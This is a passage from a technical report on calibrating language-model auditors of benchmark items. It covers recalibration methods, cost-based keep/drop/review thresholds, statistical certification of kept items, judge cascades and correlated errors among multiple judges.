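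The models in this experiment are several generations old, so the exact rates are weak evidence about current auditors. The task was also simpler than auditing, because a wrong binary label has only one possible correction. An auditor checking a coding task might be confident and still name the wrong fault.

### Token probabilities, repeated runs and other models

Confidence can come from a language model's output probabilities as well as from a score it states. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and assigns a probability to each candidate for the next token. If an auditor answers "yes" or "no" when asked whether a finding is real, the probability of "yes" can serve as its confidence.

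Token probabilities have become harder to get. According to Hsiao, Anthropic's Claude models have never returned them, Google withdrew them from Gemini 3.0 Pro onwards, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 return them only in some configurations. They may also be uninformative when the model writes its answer in a structured format. *VERDI* (Qi, Dantsev and Sun, 2026) reports that the probabilities rise above 0.999 when judges write JSON, the format BenchGuard uses for its findings. By that point the verdict is usually fixed, and the probability mostly reflects how predictable the next token is. For three Qwen models, the token probabilities tended to be higher on wrong verdicts than on right ones, with AUROCs of 0.32 to 0.49.

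Repeated sampling works with any model. The developer runs the same audit several times with some randomness and counts how often each finding appears. Tian and colleagues compared this method with the other two on JudgeBench, using ten runs per question. The table gives the ECE for three models that they single out as badly calibrated.

| Model | Stated confidence | Ten runs | Token probabilities |
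|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | 0.57 | 0.67 | 0.66 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.65 |

Repetition made calibration worse for two of the three. It detects random variation, but a model that misreads an instruction the same way ten times will appear completely certain. Repetition also costs more in an audit than in a two-way choice. Ten runs of BenchGuard with Opus 4.6 would cost about $1.20 per item, and a person or program would have to decide which findings from different runs describe the same defect.

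Comparing different models' verdicts can expose a mistake that one model makes repeatedly. Nahum and colleagues found that error detection improved as they added models and prompts to the group. But different models also miss some of the same defects, and a real defect that only one model finds gets a low score. The contaminated test data that only Opus found in ScienceAgentBench would have scored one out of five. Counting votes also ignores the reasons for each vote. Tian and colleagues instead gave several judges' verdicts and critiques to another model, which made the final decision. They report better calibration than with voting.

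*VERDI* derives a confidence score from the judge's written reasoning, with no additional calls to the model. It splits the judgement into smaller checks and measures whether those checks support the verdict, by how wide a margin, and whether the evidence is grounded in the source. A logistic regression fitted to past cases combines the three signals. The AUROC was 0.72–0.91 on public benchmarks with GPT-4.1-mini and 0.66–0.80 with the newer GPT-5.4-mini. This approach would suit audit findings, because they already cite files and line numbers that a program can look up, but nobody seems to have tested it on them.

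### Replacing the score with an observed rate

The most direct correction is to replace the stated score with the rate at which similar findings proved real. In the example, the developer would treat a score of 0.90 as 70%, 0.65 as 55% and 0.40 as 35%. This lowers the Brier score on the same 100 findings from 0.249 to 0.229. The gain would probably be smaller on new findings, because the rates come from those 100.

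The interval matters as much as the rate, because with 28 real defects out of 40 findings, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 82%. The intervals for the top two groups overlap so much that the data don't establish that a finding at 0.90 is more likely to be real than one at 0.65. A precise estimate would require 300 or more reviewed findings for each score.

*From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* similarly uses stated confidence to divide outputs into groups. People then check a random sample from each group, and the accuracy of the whole set is estimated by averaging the group rates, weighted by group size. If a later audit produced 300 findings at 0.90, 500 at 0.65 and 200 at 0.40, and the rates for those groups were 70%, 55% and 35%, the expected share of real defects would be 0.3 × 70% + 0.5 × 55% + 0.2 × 35%, or about 56%. The method still works when the stated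 confidence is wrong, as long as the samples are random and each group's rate stays the same.

When an auditor uses many different scores, each score may have too few findings to estimate a separate rate for it. Two common methods combine information from neighbouring scores.

*Isotonic recalibration* assumes only that a higher score never means a lower chance of being right. It starts from the observed rates and merges neighbouring groups whose rates are in the wrong order. The rates in the example already rise from 35% to 55% to 70%, so it does not change them. If 30 of the 40 findings at 0.65 had been real, that group's rate would be 75%, above the 70% of the top group. The method would then merge the two groups and give both scores a rate of 58 out of 80, or 72.5%. It can fit any rising curve, but with few findings it also fits random variation in the sample.

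*Logistic recalibration*, also called Platt scaling, fits a smooth curve with two parameters. A score *s* becomes

*σ*(*a* × ln(*s* / (1 − *s*)) + *b*),

where *σ*(*x*) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ). The parameter *a* stretches or compresses the scores, and *b* moves them all up or down. The best fit to the example has *a* = 0.52 and *b* = −0.25, and turns the three scores into 0.71, 0.52 and 0.39. With only two numbers to estimate, it needs fewer reviewed findings than isotonic recalibration, but it will be wrong if the true relationship has a different shape.

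A simpler version, *temperature scaling*, fixes *b* at zero and only stretches or compresses. It can be a poor choice for auditors because it moves scores towards or away from 0.5 but not across it. If most of an auditor's findings are false, as on BixBench, calibration would need to move many scores from above 0.5 to below it. In the example, temperature scaling would raise the lowest score from 0.40 to 0.46, further from the observed 35%.

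### What recalibration can't fix

None of these methods can separate findings that have the same score. Suppose that 20 of the 40 findings at 0.90 were contradictions, 18 of them real, and the other 20 were omissions, ten of them real. Recalibration gives all 40 a score of 0.70, which is too low for the contradictions and too high for the omissions. The developer could fit a separate rate for each category, but each rate would then be based on half as many findings.

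*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (2026) reports that predictors using more information than the confidence score alone could improve confidence estimates, but converting their output into a corrected version of the original score could lose the improvement. More accurate probabilities also didn't necessarily lead to better decisions about which answers to review. It therefore makes sense to judge a recalibrated score by the errors it lets through and the reviews it saves, as well as by its ECE.

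A correction that preserves the order of the scores doesn't change the ranking of findings or the AUROC, but it can change how many findings pass a fixed cutoff. In *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) kept a cutoff of 0.5 while applying a logistic correction fitted on other tasks. The share of answers that passed fell from 74% to 37%, and the average decision loss rose from 0.507 to 0.728. Any cutoff chosen for the raw scores needs to be chosen again after recalibration.

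### Reusing a correction on another benchmark

Reviewing findings takes a lot of work, so a developer would like to calibrate an auditor once and reuse the correction everywhere. Afrin and Shihab tested this with judges that rated the correctness of answers in eight areas, including mathematics, coding and summarisation. They fitted each correction on one task, applied it to another, and compared it with a correction fitted on only 16 reviewed answers from the new task. The table covers 448 such transfers with eight small open-weight judges, whose Brier scores averaged 0.414 before correction.

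| Method | Reviewed answers from | Average change in Brier score | Transfers made worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | Another task | −0.147 | 13% |
| Logistic | Another task | −0.052 | 34% |
| Isotonic | Another task | −0.078 | 33% |
| Temperature scaling | The new task | −0.171 | 9% |
| Logistic | The new task | −0.136 | 12% |

Calibrating on sixteen answers from the new task worked better than reusing a correction from another task. The best result was an average Brier score of about 0.243, only slightly better than the 0.25 a judge would get by always giving a confidence of 0.5. Most of the improvement must therefore have come from making very overconfident judges less extreme.

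Corrections fitted on another task may do more harm to stronger judges, which have less overconfidence to remove. Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model, started with a Brier score of 0.232. A logistic correction from another task made that score worse by 0.052 on average, while one fitted on 16 answers from the new task improved it by 0.052 and never made it worse. This result is only suggestive because the study included no other frontier model.

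Comparing the judge's accuracy on the two tasks did not reliably predict which corrections would fail. Afrin and Shihab illustrate why with a hypothetical judge that gives half its judgments a score of 0.25 and half a score of 0.75. On one task the scores match its accuracy, so 25% of the judgments scored 0.25 are right, as are 75% of those scored 0.75. On another task the two rates are reversed. Overall accuracy is 50% on both tasks, but on the second, judgments with the higher score are more likely to be wrong.

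A developer should therefore review a random sample of findings from each confidence band on every new benchmark before relying on old rates. The same applies after a change of model or prompt, because either can change what a score of 0.90 means. Sixteen findings may be enough to reveal that an old correction is badly wrong, but they cannot show that precision is high. Even if all 16 were real, the 95% interval for precision would extend down to 81%.

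## Setting thresholds for automatic decisions and human review

A developer with a calibrated probability that an item is defective can keep the item, drop it or send it to a person for review. The best choice depends on how harmful it would be to keep a defective item or drop a sound one, and on how much a review costs.

### The cost of each action

Let *p* be the calibrated probability that an item is defective, *B* the loss from keeping a defective item, and *G* the loss from dropping a good one. Let *R* be the loss from reviewing an item, assuming the review is always correct.

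| Action | Cost if the item is defective | Cost if it is sound | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep | *B* | 0 | *pB* |
| Drop | 0 | *G* | (1 − *p*)*G* |
| Review | *R* | *R* | *R* |

Keeping is cheaper than reviewing when *pB* < *R*, and dropping is cheaper than reviewing when (1 − *p*)*G* < *R*. The developer should therefore

- keep the item if *p* < *R*/*B*,
- drop it if *p* > 1 − *R*/*G*, and
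- review it otherwise.

Suppose a developer assigns a loss of 1 to reviewing an item, 20 to releasing a bad one and 5 to dropping a good one. The cut-offs are then 1/20 = 0.05 and 1 − 1/5 = 0.80. The developer keeps an item with a 3% chance of being defective, reviews one with a 40% chance and drops one with a 90% chance.

The rule only works with calibrated probabilities. In the calibration example, the developer would drop an item based on its raw score of 0.90 but review it based on its corrected score of 0.70.

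The review band vanishes when the two cut-offs meet or cross, which happens when *R* ≥ *BG*/(*B* + *G*). In the example, this happens if a review costs 4 units or more, perhaps because only a few specialists can judge the item. The developer then has to either keep or drop the item without review, and should drop it if *p* > *G*/(*B* + *G*), which is 0.20 in the example.

The costs can differ between items in the same benchmark. Hard items are often the most valuable, so they often warrant a higher *G*, and raising *G* from 5 to 20 moves the drop cut-off from 0.80 to 0.95. If the developer can replace an item for the cost of one review (*G* = 1), there is no review band, and it makes sense to drop any item with more than about a 5% chance of being defective.

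Reviewers also make mistakes. If they miss 20% of defects and wrongly reject 10% of sound items, the expected cost of a review is 1 + 0.2 × 20*p* + 0.1 × 5(1 − *p*), or 1.5 + 3.5*p*. The keep cut-off rises from 0.05 to 0.09 and the drop cut-off falls from 0.80 to 0.41, so the developer should send far fewer items to review.

Automatic repair requires a separate estimate of the probability that an item is still defective after the repair. Releasing a defective item incurs the loss *B*, so repairing without review has a lower expected loss than reviewing only if that probability is below *R*/*B*, which is 5% in the example. Passing automatic checks like Aggarwal and Hu's is not enough to show that the probability is this low.

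### What remains among the unflagged items

Suppose an auditor with 60% recall and a 10% false positive rate checks 1,000 items. The table shows the result for two base rates.

| | 25% of items defective | 5% of items defective |
|---|---|---|
| Defective items flagged | 150 | 30 |
| Sound items flagged | 75 | 95 |
| Precision | 67% | 24% |
| Defective items not flagged | 100 | 20 |
| Sound items not flagged | 675 | 855 |
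| Defective share of unflagged items | 12.9% | 2.3% |

With the example costs, the developer of the 5% benchmark should keep the unflagged items and review the 125 flagged ones. On the 25% benchmark, too many of the flagged items are good to drop them all without review, and too many of the unflagged ones are bad to keep them all. Every item therefore needs review, and the auditor saves no work. Keeping the unflagged items without review would save 775 reviews but release 100 bad items, which would cost 2,000 units.

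A stricter threshold for flags makes it safer to drop flagged items but riskier to keep the rest. Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 items, 250 of them defective, and its developer counts only the auditor's most confident findings, which lowers recall to 30% and the false positive rate to 2%. The auditor now flags 75 defective items and 15 sound ones, a precision of 83%, so the developer can drop them all. But the other 175 defective items are unflagged, and they make up 19% of the items that remain.

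A developer who wants to keep unflagged items without review needs an auditor with high recall. At a 25% base rate and a 10% false positive rate, recall must exceed 86% for fewer than 5% of the unflagged items to be defective. Few auditors have reached that level except on clear-cut cases. The problem is worse on very hard benchmarks. Zhai and colleagues had to revise 46% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, and at that base rate the auditor in the table would leave 27% of the unflagged items defective.

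When *EpiQAL* (2026) built its epidemiology benchmark, three automatic checkers each voted three times on every answer option. The checkers accepted 86–94% of the options, depending on the subset, and rejected 4–10%. People had to decide only 1.5–3.9%, but because each question has several options, 6–12% of the questions needed a person. These figures show how much work the checkers saved, but not how many of the accepted options were right.

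*RARE* (2026), which presents a framework for testing document retrieval, reports both wrong rejections and wrong acceptances. Eight researchers checked 240 decisions from each of two language-model filters, half of them rejections and half acceptances.

| | Rejected items that were flawed | Accepted items that were flawed |
|---|---|---|
| Information filter | 69 of 120 (57.5%) | 8 of 120 (6.7%) |
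| Question filter | 61 of 120 (50.8%) | 12 of 120 (10%) |

The developers accept this loss of sound items because they consider keeping a flawed question worse than losing a sound one. The numbers support dropping the rejected items if keeping a bad item is at least as harmful as losing a good one. Keeping the accepted items is harder to justify, since 7–10% is above the keep cut-off in the example.

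The information filter's reported recall of 90% is probably too high, because the researchers sampled equal numbers of accepted and rejected items. If the filter rejected only one item in ten, its recall would be about 49%. The cost rule uses the rates of 57.5% for rejected items and 6.7% for accepted items, which don't have this problem because each comes from a separate random sample.

### Certifying a band with human labels

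A developer can measure those rates on a new benchmark without knowing the auditor's recall. They take a random sample of the items the rule would keep, have people review the sample without seeing the auditor's verdicts, and count the defects.

If a share *q* of the band is defective, a random sample of *n* items contains no defects with probability (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For *q* = 5% and *n* = 59, that probability is just under 5%. Finding no defects in 59 random items therefore supports a defect rate below 5% at 95% confidence. Supporting a rate below 1% at the same confidence requires 299 random items with no defects.

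The test is strict enough that a sound band can easily fail it. The last column below gives the chance that a band with a true defect rate of 2% passes the 5% test.

| Defects allowed | Sample needed for a rate below 5% | Sample needed for a rate below 1% | Chance that a 2% band passes the 5% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 299 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 473 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 628 | 55% |

The developer has to choose a row before starting. If they plan for 59 items, find a defect and then extend the sample to 93, a bad band gets a second chance to pass, and the true confidence is below 95%.

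Small bands need somewhat smaller samples. In a band of 200 items, a sample of 51 with no defects is enough to show that fewer than 5% are defective. To show a rate below 1%, the developer would still have to review 155 of the 200 and might as well review them all.

Certifying a band for dropping takes much less work. With a drop cut-off of 0.80, the developer has to show that fewer than 20% of the flagged items are sound. Fourteen flagged items are enough if all of them are defective, but if two are sound, the developer needs 30. In Wang and colleagues' audit of SWE-bench Verified, reviewers confirmed 23 of 25 major findings, which would fall just short.

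All these numbers hold only if the reviewers are right. If they miss one defect in five, the 59-item test shows only that the defect rate is below 6.25%.

A band can also have an acceptable average defect rate while containing a group of items with a much higher one. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) gives an example from surgery, where software analyses videos of operations to confirm that the surgeon has a safe view of the anatomy. With a threshold set to allow 10% false confirmations, the overall rate was about 10%, but the rate was 17–21% on videos that experts disagreed about. For one version of the software, the share of cases it correctly confirmed in time fell from 33% to 11% when the threshold also had to control the rate on those videos.

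In a benchmark, the equivalent group might be long coding tasks or instructions that are arguably underspecified. A developer who suspects a problem in such a group can certify it separately, but each group needs its own sample. With five groups tested at 95% confidence, the chance of wrongly certifying at least one could be as high as 23%. Testing each at 99% keeps that chance below 5%, but requires reviewing 90 items per group, 450 in total, and finding them all sound.

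Random sampling is especially important when the errors follow a pattern. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) examines a collection of 400,000 labelled documents whose categories had never been clearly defined. The same mistakes recur throughout the data, so a model trained on the labels learns them and gives wrong labels high confidence scores. A developer who reviewed only low-confidence items would miss those errors.

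If a second model checks the sample, people must first measure that model's errors, which also takes human labels. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* compares the number of labels this requires with the number needed to check a random sample directly. On MMLU-Pro, using a second model saved labels in only six of 56 pairings, and on MMMU-Pro it never did. Claude Sonnet 5 correctly judged 84% of GPT-5.5's answers, yet using it as the checker would have taken four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. When most answers are correct, a checker can be accurate overall and still be bad at spotting the wrong ones.

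### Trust or Escalate

The tests above certify a band whose threshold the developer has already chosen. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, use human labels to choose the threshold itself. Their judge compares two responses and picks the one that most people would prefer. It gives a verdict only if its confidence is at least *λ*. The aim is that

P(the judge agrees with people | confidence ≥ *λ*) ≥ 1 − *α*,

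where *α* is the share of disagreements that the user will tolerate. The procedure may pick a bad threshold if the labelled sample is unlucky, and *δ* limits the chance of this. With *α* = 10% and *δ* = 10%, there is at least a 90% chance of choosing a threshold above which the judge agrees with people at least 90% of the time.

Jung and colleagues compute the confidence score using *simulated annotators*. They show the model five examples of one person's preferences and ask it to predict that person's verdict on a new pair. They do this for five people and average the probabilities. Confidence is low when the simulated people disagree.

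This roughly halved GPT-4 Turbo's calibration error on one dataset, from 0.217 with ordinary token probabilities to 0.095. Replacing the people's real preferences with random ones still lowered the error to 0.113, so most of the improvement came from showing the model varied examples and averaging the results, not from imitating particular people. This is useful for audits, where a developer may not have several experts' verdicts on the same items.

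The procedure then sets the threshold:

1. Collect a calibration set of examples with human labels. The main experiments used 500.
2. Start with a very high threshold and count the judge's disagreements with people among the examples above it.
3. Calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. This is the highest rate that would produce so few disagreements with a probability of at least *δ*.
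4. If the limit is no higher than *α*, lower the threshold and repeat.
5. Stop at the first failure and use the last threshold that passed.

Here is an invented example with *α* and *δ* both at 10%.

| Threshold | Examples above it | Disagreements | Observed rate | Upper limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 60 | 1 | 1.7% | 6.3% | Pass |
| 0.90 | 120 | 6 | 5.0% | 8.6% | Pass |
| 0.80 | 200 | 17 | 8.5% | 11.6% | Fail |

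The procedure selects a threshold of 0.90. The observed rate at 0.80 is also below 10%, but 200 examples are too few to rule out a true rate above 10%. Testing many thresholds normally makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by chance. *Fixed-sequence testing* avoids this by setting the order of the tests in advance and stopping at the first failure. A bad threshold can then pass only if the first bad one tested passes, and the probability of that is at most *δ*.

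Jung and colleagues tested the method on 1,000 random splits of each dataset. They also let a cheap model judge first and pass uncertain cases to stronger ones. They divided *δ* among the models so that the overall guarantee still held. In the table, coverage is the share of pairs that got a verdict, and success is the share of splits in which agreement reached the target.

| Method | Summaries, 90% target: coverage | Success | Chat responses, 85% target: coverage | Success |
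|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, confidence taken at face value | 89.6% | 42.0% | 95.2% | 0.1% |
| GPT-4 Turbo, threshold from observed rates | 57.7% | 47.5% | 60.9% | 54.4% |
| Cascade with upper limits | 55.7% | 90.8% | 63.2% | 91.0% |

Taking the confidence scores at face value almost never worked on chat responses. Choosing a threshold from observed rates worked only slightly more than half the time, as expected, because the true rate is about as likely to be above the observed rate as below it. Using the upper limits instead fixed this with little effect on coverage.

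The guarantee assumes that the calibration examples and the new cases are independent draws from the same source. The method also relies on the disagreement rate generally rising as the threshold falls. If the judge's most confident verdicts are often wrong, the procedure stops immediately and accepts nothing. In one test, the method still met its target in over 90% of splits when the calibration set contained responses from one group of chatbots and the new cases came from another. Changing the group of chatbots is a mild change compared with moving from one benchmark to another.

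### From preferences to defects

Jung and colleagues guarantee agreement with people's preferences, which isn't the same as finding defects in items. A developer could use the same procedure with experts' verdicts on items as the labels, but needs separate thresholds for "sound" and "defective" verdicts, each with its own labels and tolerated error rate. If all verdicts were pooled, an auditor could meet a 90% target on a benchmark with 5% defective items by calling every item sound. With the example costs, the tolerated error rates would be 5% for "sound" verdicts and 20% for "defective" ones.

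The procedure also covers only choices between two options, so an auditor that chooses among several repairs or defect categories needs a different method. *Localize-Then-Decide Guarantees for LLM Judgments* (2026) explains that the pairwise approach fails with more options because the error rate no longer rises steadily as the threshold falls. Its method first narrows the options to a shortlist, then picks one only when confidence is high enough.

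An uncertain auditor can also look for more evidence before anyone reviews the item. In *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026), an uncertain judge searches the web and tries again, and the system sets the case aside for human review only if the judge is still uncertain. This could suit answer keys that depend on facts. The experiments didn't include the human review, so they don't show how well people would do on the remaining cases, which are probably the hardest.

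### Accepting confident verdicts with JEV

*JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar cascade with current models. JEV is a commercial model that returns a decision and a probability for each possible label, without written reasoning. It costs less than 0.4% as much per judgement as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The cascade accepts JEV's verdict if JEV's highest label probability reaches a threshold and otherwise uses GPT-6 Astra's.

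With a confidence threshold of 0.9, fixed before the test, the cascade passed 31% of the 1,610 response pairs from JEV to GPT-6. Those pairs contained 85% of JEV's errors. The cascade cost 41% as much as GPT-6 alone and was right on 93.4% of all pairs, compared with 92.5% for GPT-6. It could beat GPT-6 because the two models make different mistakes, and JEV's are mostly in its uncertain verdicts.

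The savings depended on the task. On RewardBench, which has mostly ordinary comparisons, JEV escalated a quarter of the pairs. On JudgeBench, where the judge often has to work out a correct answer, it escalated 65%, and the cascade was slightly less accurate than GPT-6 alone (92.2% against 93.0%).

Li and colleagues allowed the cascade to be at most two percentage points less accurate than GPT-6, instead of specifying how bad each error would be. They note that if it were known how bad a wrong verdict is relative to an escalation, the threshold would follow from that ratio, an idea that goes back to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow. They compared two ways of choosing a threshold from labelled pairs, which required either the observed loss in accuracy or the upper 95% confidence limit on that loss to be within two points.

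In simulations, the observed-loss rule chose a threshold that exceeded the tolerance 40–50% of the time, however many labels it used. The pessimistic rule did so about 5% of the time with 96 labels, and 0.6% of the time when each benchmark had its own threshold. In one of the main tests, the observed-loss rule chose a threshold of 0.7 for a cascade with GPT-5.6 Sol, which then lost 4.8 points on JudgeBench. Only 32 of the 96 pairs used to set that threshold came from JudgeBench, so the easier pairs masked the loss on JudgeBench.

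The team then tried the pessimistic rule live on two new sets of pairs, with 100 labels for each. JEV was much weaker on these, at 76% accuracy against GPT-6's 90%, and the rule set strict thresholds of 0.95 and 0.99. The cascade matched GPT-6's accuracy but sent it 74% of the pairs, so the cost fell by only a quarter. A developer whose auditor is weak on their benchmark should likewise expect the rule to control errors but leave most items for review.

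JEV's confidence was much less useful on some kinds of input:

- When the worse response was the more elaborately written one, JEV was wrong on 7.9% of the pairs where its confidence was at least 0.9, compared with 1.5% when the better response was the more elaborate.
- On pairs that tested strict formatting instructions, the AUROC of its confidence was 0.57, barely better than chance.
- On long answers with no reference text to check against, JEV was right 53.5% of the time with an average confidence of 0.91, and its AUROC was 0.50. No threshold can help there. The two GPT models tested on the same answers did no better.

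These failures are relevant to audits because a polished explanation could make a wrong reference answer look right, and many overly strict tests depend on formatting details. An auditor without a source to check against may have the same difficulty that JEV had with the long answers.

Passing uncertain cases to a stronger model also can't correct errors that both models make. JEV made 75 errors on JudgeBench, and GPT-6 made 15 of the same ones. Similarly, if both auditors overlook a defect in a benchmark item, only human review of the kept items would reveal it.

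One part of the study comes close to an audit of labels. Each item in HaluEval is an answer with a label for whether the supplied evidence supports it. A team member re-examined cases from a sample of 240 without seeing the labels or the models' verdicts. JEV and GPT-6 had both disagreed with the label in 26 of these cases, and the evidence contradicted or failed to support the label in 24 of the 26. Disagreement by both models was therefore a strong sign of a label error on this task, where each item contains all the necessary evidence. We can infer little from this result about items that need outside knowledge, and 24 of 26 is slightly too few to certify a precision above 80%.

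### Guarantees for a whole dataset

A developer may care more about how many defects the finished benchmark contains than about the error rate in one band. *Probably Approximately Correct Labels* (Candès, Ilyas and Zrnic, 2025) describes a method that limits errors across a whole dataset. A model labels every item, and experts relabel the uncertain ones. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − *α*, at most a share *ε* of the final labels are wrong.

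To apply this to an audit, the developer labels every item "sound" by default and uses the auditor's probability of a defect as the uncertainty score. Experts review a random sample from the whole benchmark. For each possible cut-off, the developer calculates an upper limit on the share of all items that are defective and score at or below that cut-off. Experts then review every item that scores at or above the lowest cut-off at which this limit exceeds *ε*.

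With *ε* = 1% and 95% confidence, the sample needs 299 random draws. If experts find defective items in the sample, the developer can keep every item that scores below the lowest-scoring defective one and has to send the rest for review. A single defective item with a very low score therefore sends most of the benchmark to reviewers, which is the right result if the auditor's scores are that unreliable. With a larger sample of 473 draws, the developer could use the second-lowest-scoring defective item as the cutoff instead.

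The limit counts errors as a share of the whole dataset, including the items that experts reviewed. In a benchmark of 1,000 items, *ε* = 1% allows ten defective ones to remain. If the developer kept only 400 items without review, all ten could be among those 400, an error rate of 2.5%. If the experts are right, the guarantee holds for any fixed dataset, however good or bad the scores are, because the only randomness is in the sampling.

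*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for limiting the share of errors among labels accepted without review. The method accepts a new label if its uncertainty is much lower than that of the mistakes the model made on a human-labelled sample. On a set of hard mathematics problems, with a target error rate of 5%, 4.7% of the accepted labels were wrong, compared with 11.3% for a competing method.

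That guarantee limits the average error rate over many repetitions, so the error rate on a single benchmark can exceed the target. The method also needs examples of the model's mistakes. On the benchmark with a 5% base rate, a random sample of 200 items would contain only about four defective items that the auditor missed.

A general weakness of these methods is how much human labelling they need. *Promises and Pitfalls of Threshold-based Auto-labeling* (Vishwakarma, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found that even a seemingly bad model can accurately label a good part of a dataset, but that proving this may take a prohibitive amount of labelled data. Fixing the sample size in advance wastes some of the labelling, because the developer can't stop early when the answer is already clear.

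*Not All Mislabels Are Equal* (Lin, Krever and colleagues, 2026) uses a *confidence sequence*, an interval that remains valid however often the developer looks at it. Experts check one label at a time and stop when the interval is narrow enough. The method also predicts which groups of labels are most uncertain, samples more from those groups, and weights the results to correct for the uneven sampling. Bad predictions widen the interval but do not invalidate it.

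Measuring the share of wrong labels to within two percentage points took a median of 790 checks on CIFAR-10N (images labeled by crowd workers), 1,394 on ReImageNet (also images) and 281 on CleanCoNLL (text with names labeled). A standard bound for a fixed-size sample needs more than 4,000 checks for each dataset. Most of the saving came from using a better interval around the estimate, since choosing labels at random with the same interval took only 4–24% more checks than choosing them by predicted uncertainty.

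*Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) presents a related method that uses a language model's judgements to help choose which items people check. The developer can also stop the human checks early.

Many benchmarks have fewer than 1,394 items, so measuring the defect rate that precisely could require reviewing every item. Showing that a band's rate is below 5% usually takes far fewer reviews. Nobody seems to have tested any of these guarantees on a language model's audit of complete benchmark items, with their instructions, graders and environments. The guarantees would still hold if the developer samples at random, but the number of reviews saved would depend on how well the auditor's scores separate sound items from defective ones.

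## Checking the triage after it runs

After triage, some items have gone straight into the benchmark, some have been dropped or repaired, and people have reviewed the rest. Mistakes are easy to miss because a defective item that the triage kept looks like a sound one. The most direct check is to have people review random samples of the items that the triage automatically kept and of those it automatically dropped. Other checks take less work or show what went wrong.

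### When auditors make the same mistakes

Agreement between several auditors is strong evidence only if they make different mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models' answers to MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, whereas random choice among the wrong options would give 33%. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies.

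Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the effect on a panel of nine models from seven families. The models judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the most common answer among 100 people counted as correct. The average correlation between two models' errors was *φ* = 0.39. The number of independent votes that *k* such judges are worth is

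*n* = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*).

Nine judges are equivalent to 2.2 independent votes, and three are equivalent to 1.7. With this correlation, adding judges can't raise that number above 1/*φ*, or about 2.6. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, while independent judges of the same accuracy would be wrong about 0.02% of the time. Some of those errors may be defensible readings, because the sample included many sentences that people disagree about. But even on items where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were equivalent to only 2.7 independent votes.

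Correlated errors between auditors can have a large effect on triage. Suppose 100 of 1,000 items are defective, and three auditors each have 80% recall and a 10% false positive rate. Suppose also that all three return the same verdict on a random 39% of items and err independently on the rest, which gives any two auditors an error correlation of 0.39.

| | One auditor | Three with shared errors | Three independent |
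|---|---|---|---|
| Items that every auditor flags | 170 | 98 | 52 |
| Share of these that are defective | 47% | 64% | 98% |
| Items that no auditor flags | 830 | 724 | 657 |
| Share of these that are defective | 2.4% | 1.1% | 0.1% |

With the earlier drop cut-off of 0.80, a developer who assumed independence would drop all 98 items that the three auditors flagged, including 36 sound ones.

Choosing auditors from different companies helps less than one might expect. Kohli's three most correlated pairs all came from different companies. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied how often two models accept the same false claim. If the models' error rates on false claims are *p*₁ and *p*₂ and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the rate of shared errors is

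*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂)).

If the models have error rates of 10% and 5%, both are wrong on 0.5% of false claims when their errors are independent, and on up to 5% when they aren't. In one test, with verdicts read from the models' internal activations, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26. But shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%, and they rose slightly when the activations were read another way. A less accurate auditor can therefore cancel the benefit of a more diverse pair.

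Adding judges doesn't solve the problem either. Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges were worth only about two votes on the same kind of task. In panels of five or seven, replacing one or two of the strongest models with weaker but less similar ones raised accuracy by 0.1–1.1 percentage points. Even using a different type of model may not help. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of JEV, the model that returns label probabilities without written reasoning.

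These studies all concern judgements of answers or claims, so the correlation between models auditing benchmark items could be different. A developer can measure it by counting how often the models' unanimous verdicts are wrong on a human-reviewed sample.

Gorbett and colleagues also describe a check that needs no human labels. Each model judges a claim and its opposite in separate prompts. A model that accepts both is wrong about one of them, so two models that do this share an error. For an audit, the claims could be "the instruction specifies every format the tests require" and "the tests require a format the instruction doesn't specify". This check gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models accept the false claim and reject the true one, which makes their answers consistent but wrong.

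### An auditor related to a tested model

An auditor may also make the same mistakes as the models that the benchmark will test. It might answer a question wrongly, label the key as faulty and drop the item. Another model from the same company is more likely than its rivals to make the same mistake, so dropping the item would improve that model's score relative to theirs.

No published study appears to have measured this in item audits. The closest evidence comes from Kim and colleagues, who used one model's answers instead of the official key to grade other models. Each judge model overstated the accuracy of weaker models, often most for those from its own company, because it marked wrong answers as correct when they matched its own.

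Wang and colleagues used a version of Claude Opus as their auditor, so their leaderboards allow a rough check for whether the audit favored Claude systems. After they removed the flagged tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the new top 15 included six systems built only on Claude and four built on another named company's model. Both groups had gained an average of about 11.7 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench 2, the four Claude systems in the top 15 gained 10.7 points and the other 11 gained 10.8. These results show no sign of an advantage for Claude, although they cover only the leading systems, which differ in more than their models. A developer can test for such an advantage more directly by repeating the audit with another company's model and comparing how each set of removals changes the scores.

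### Why scores rise after filtering

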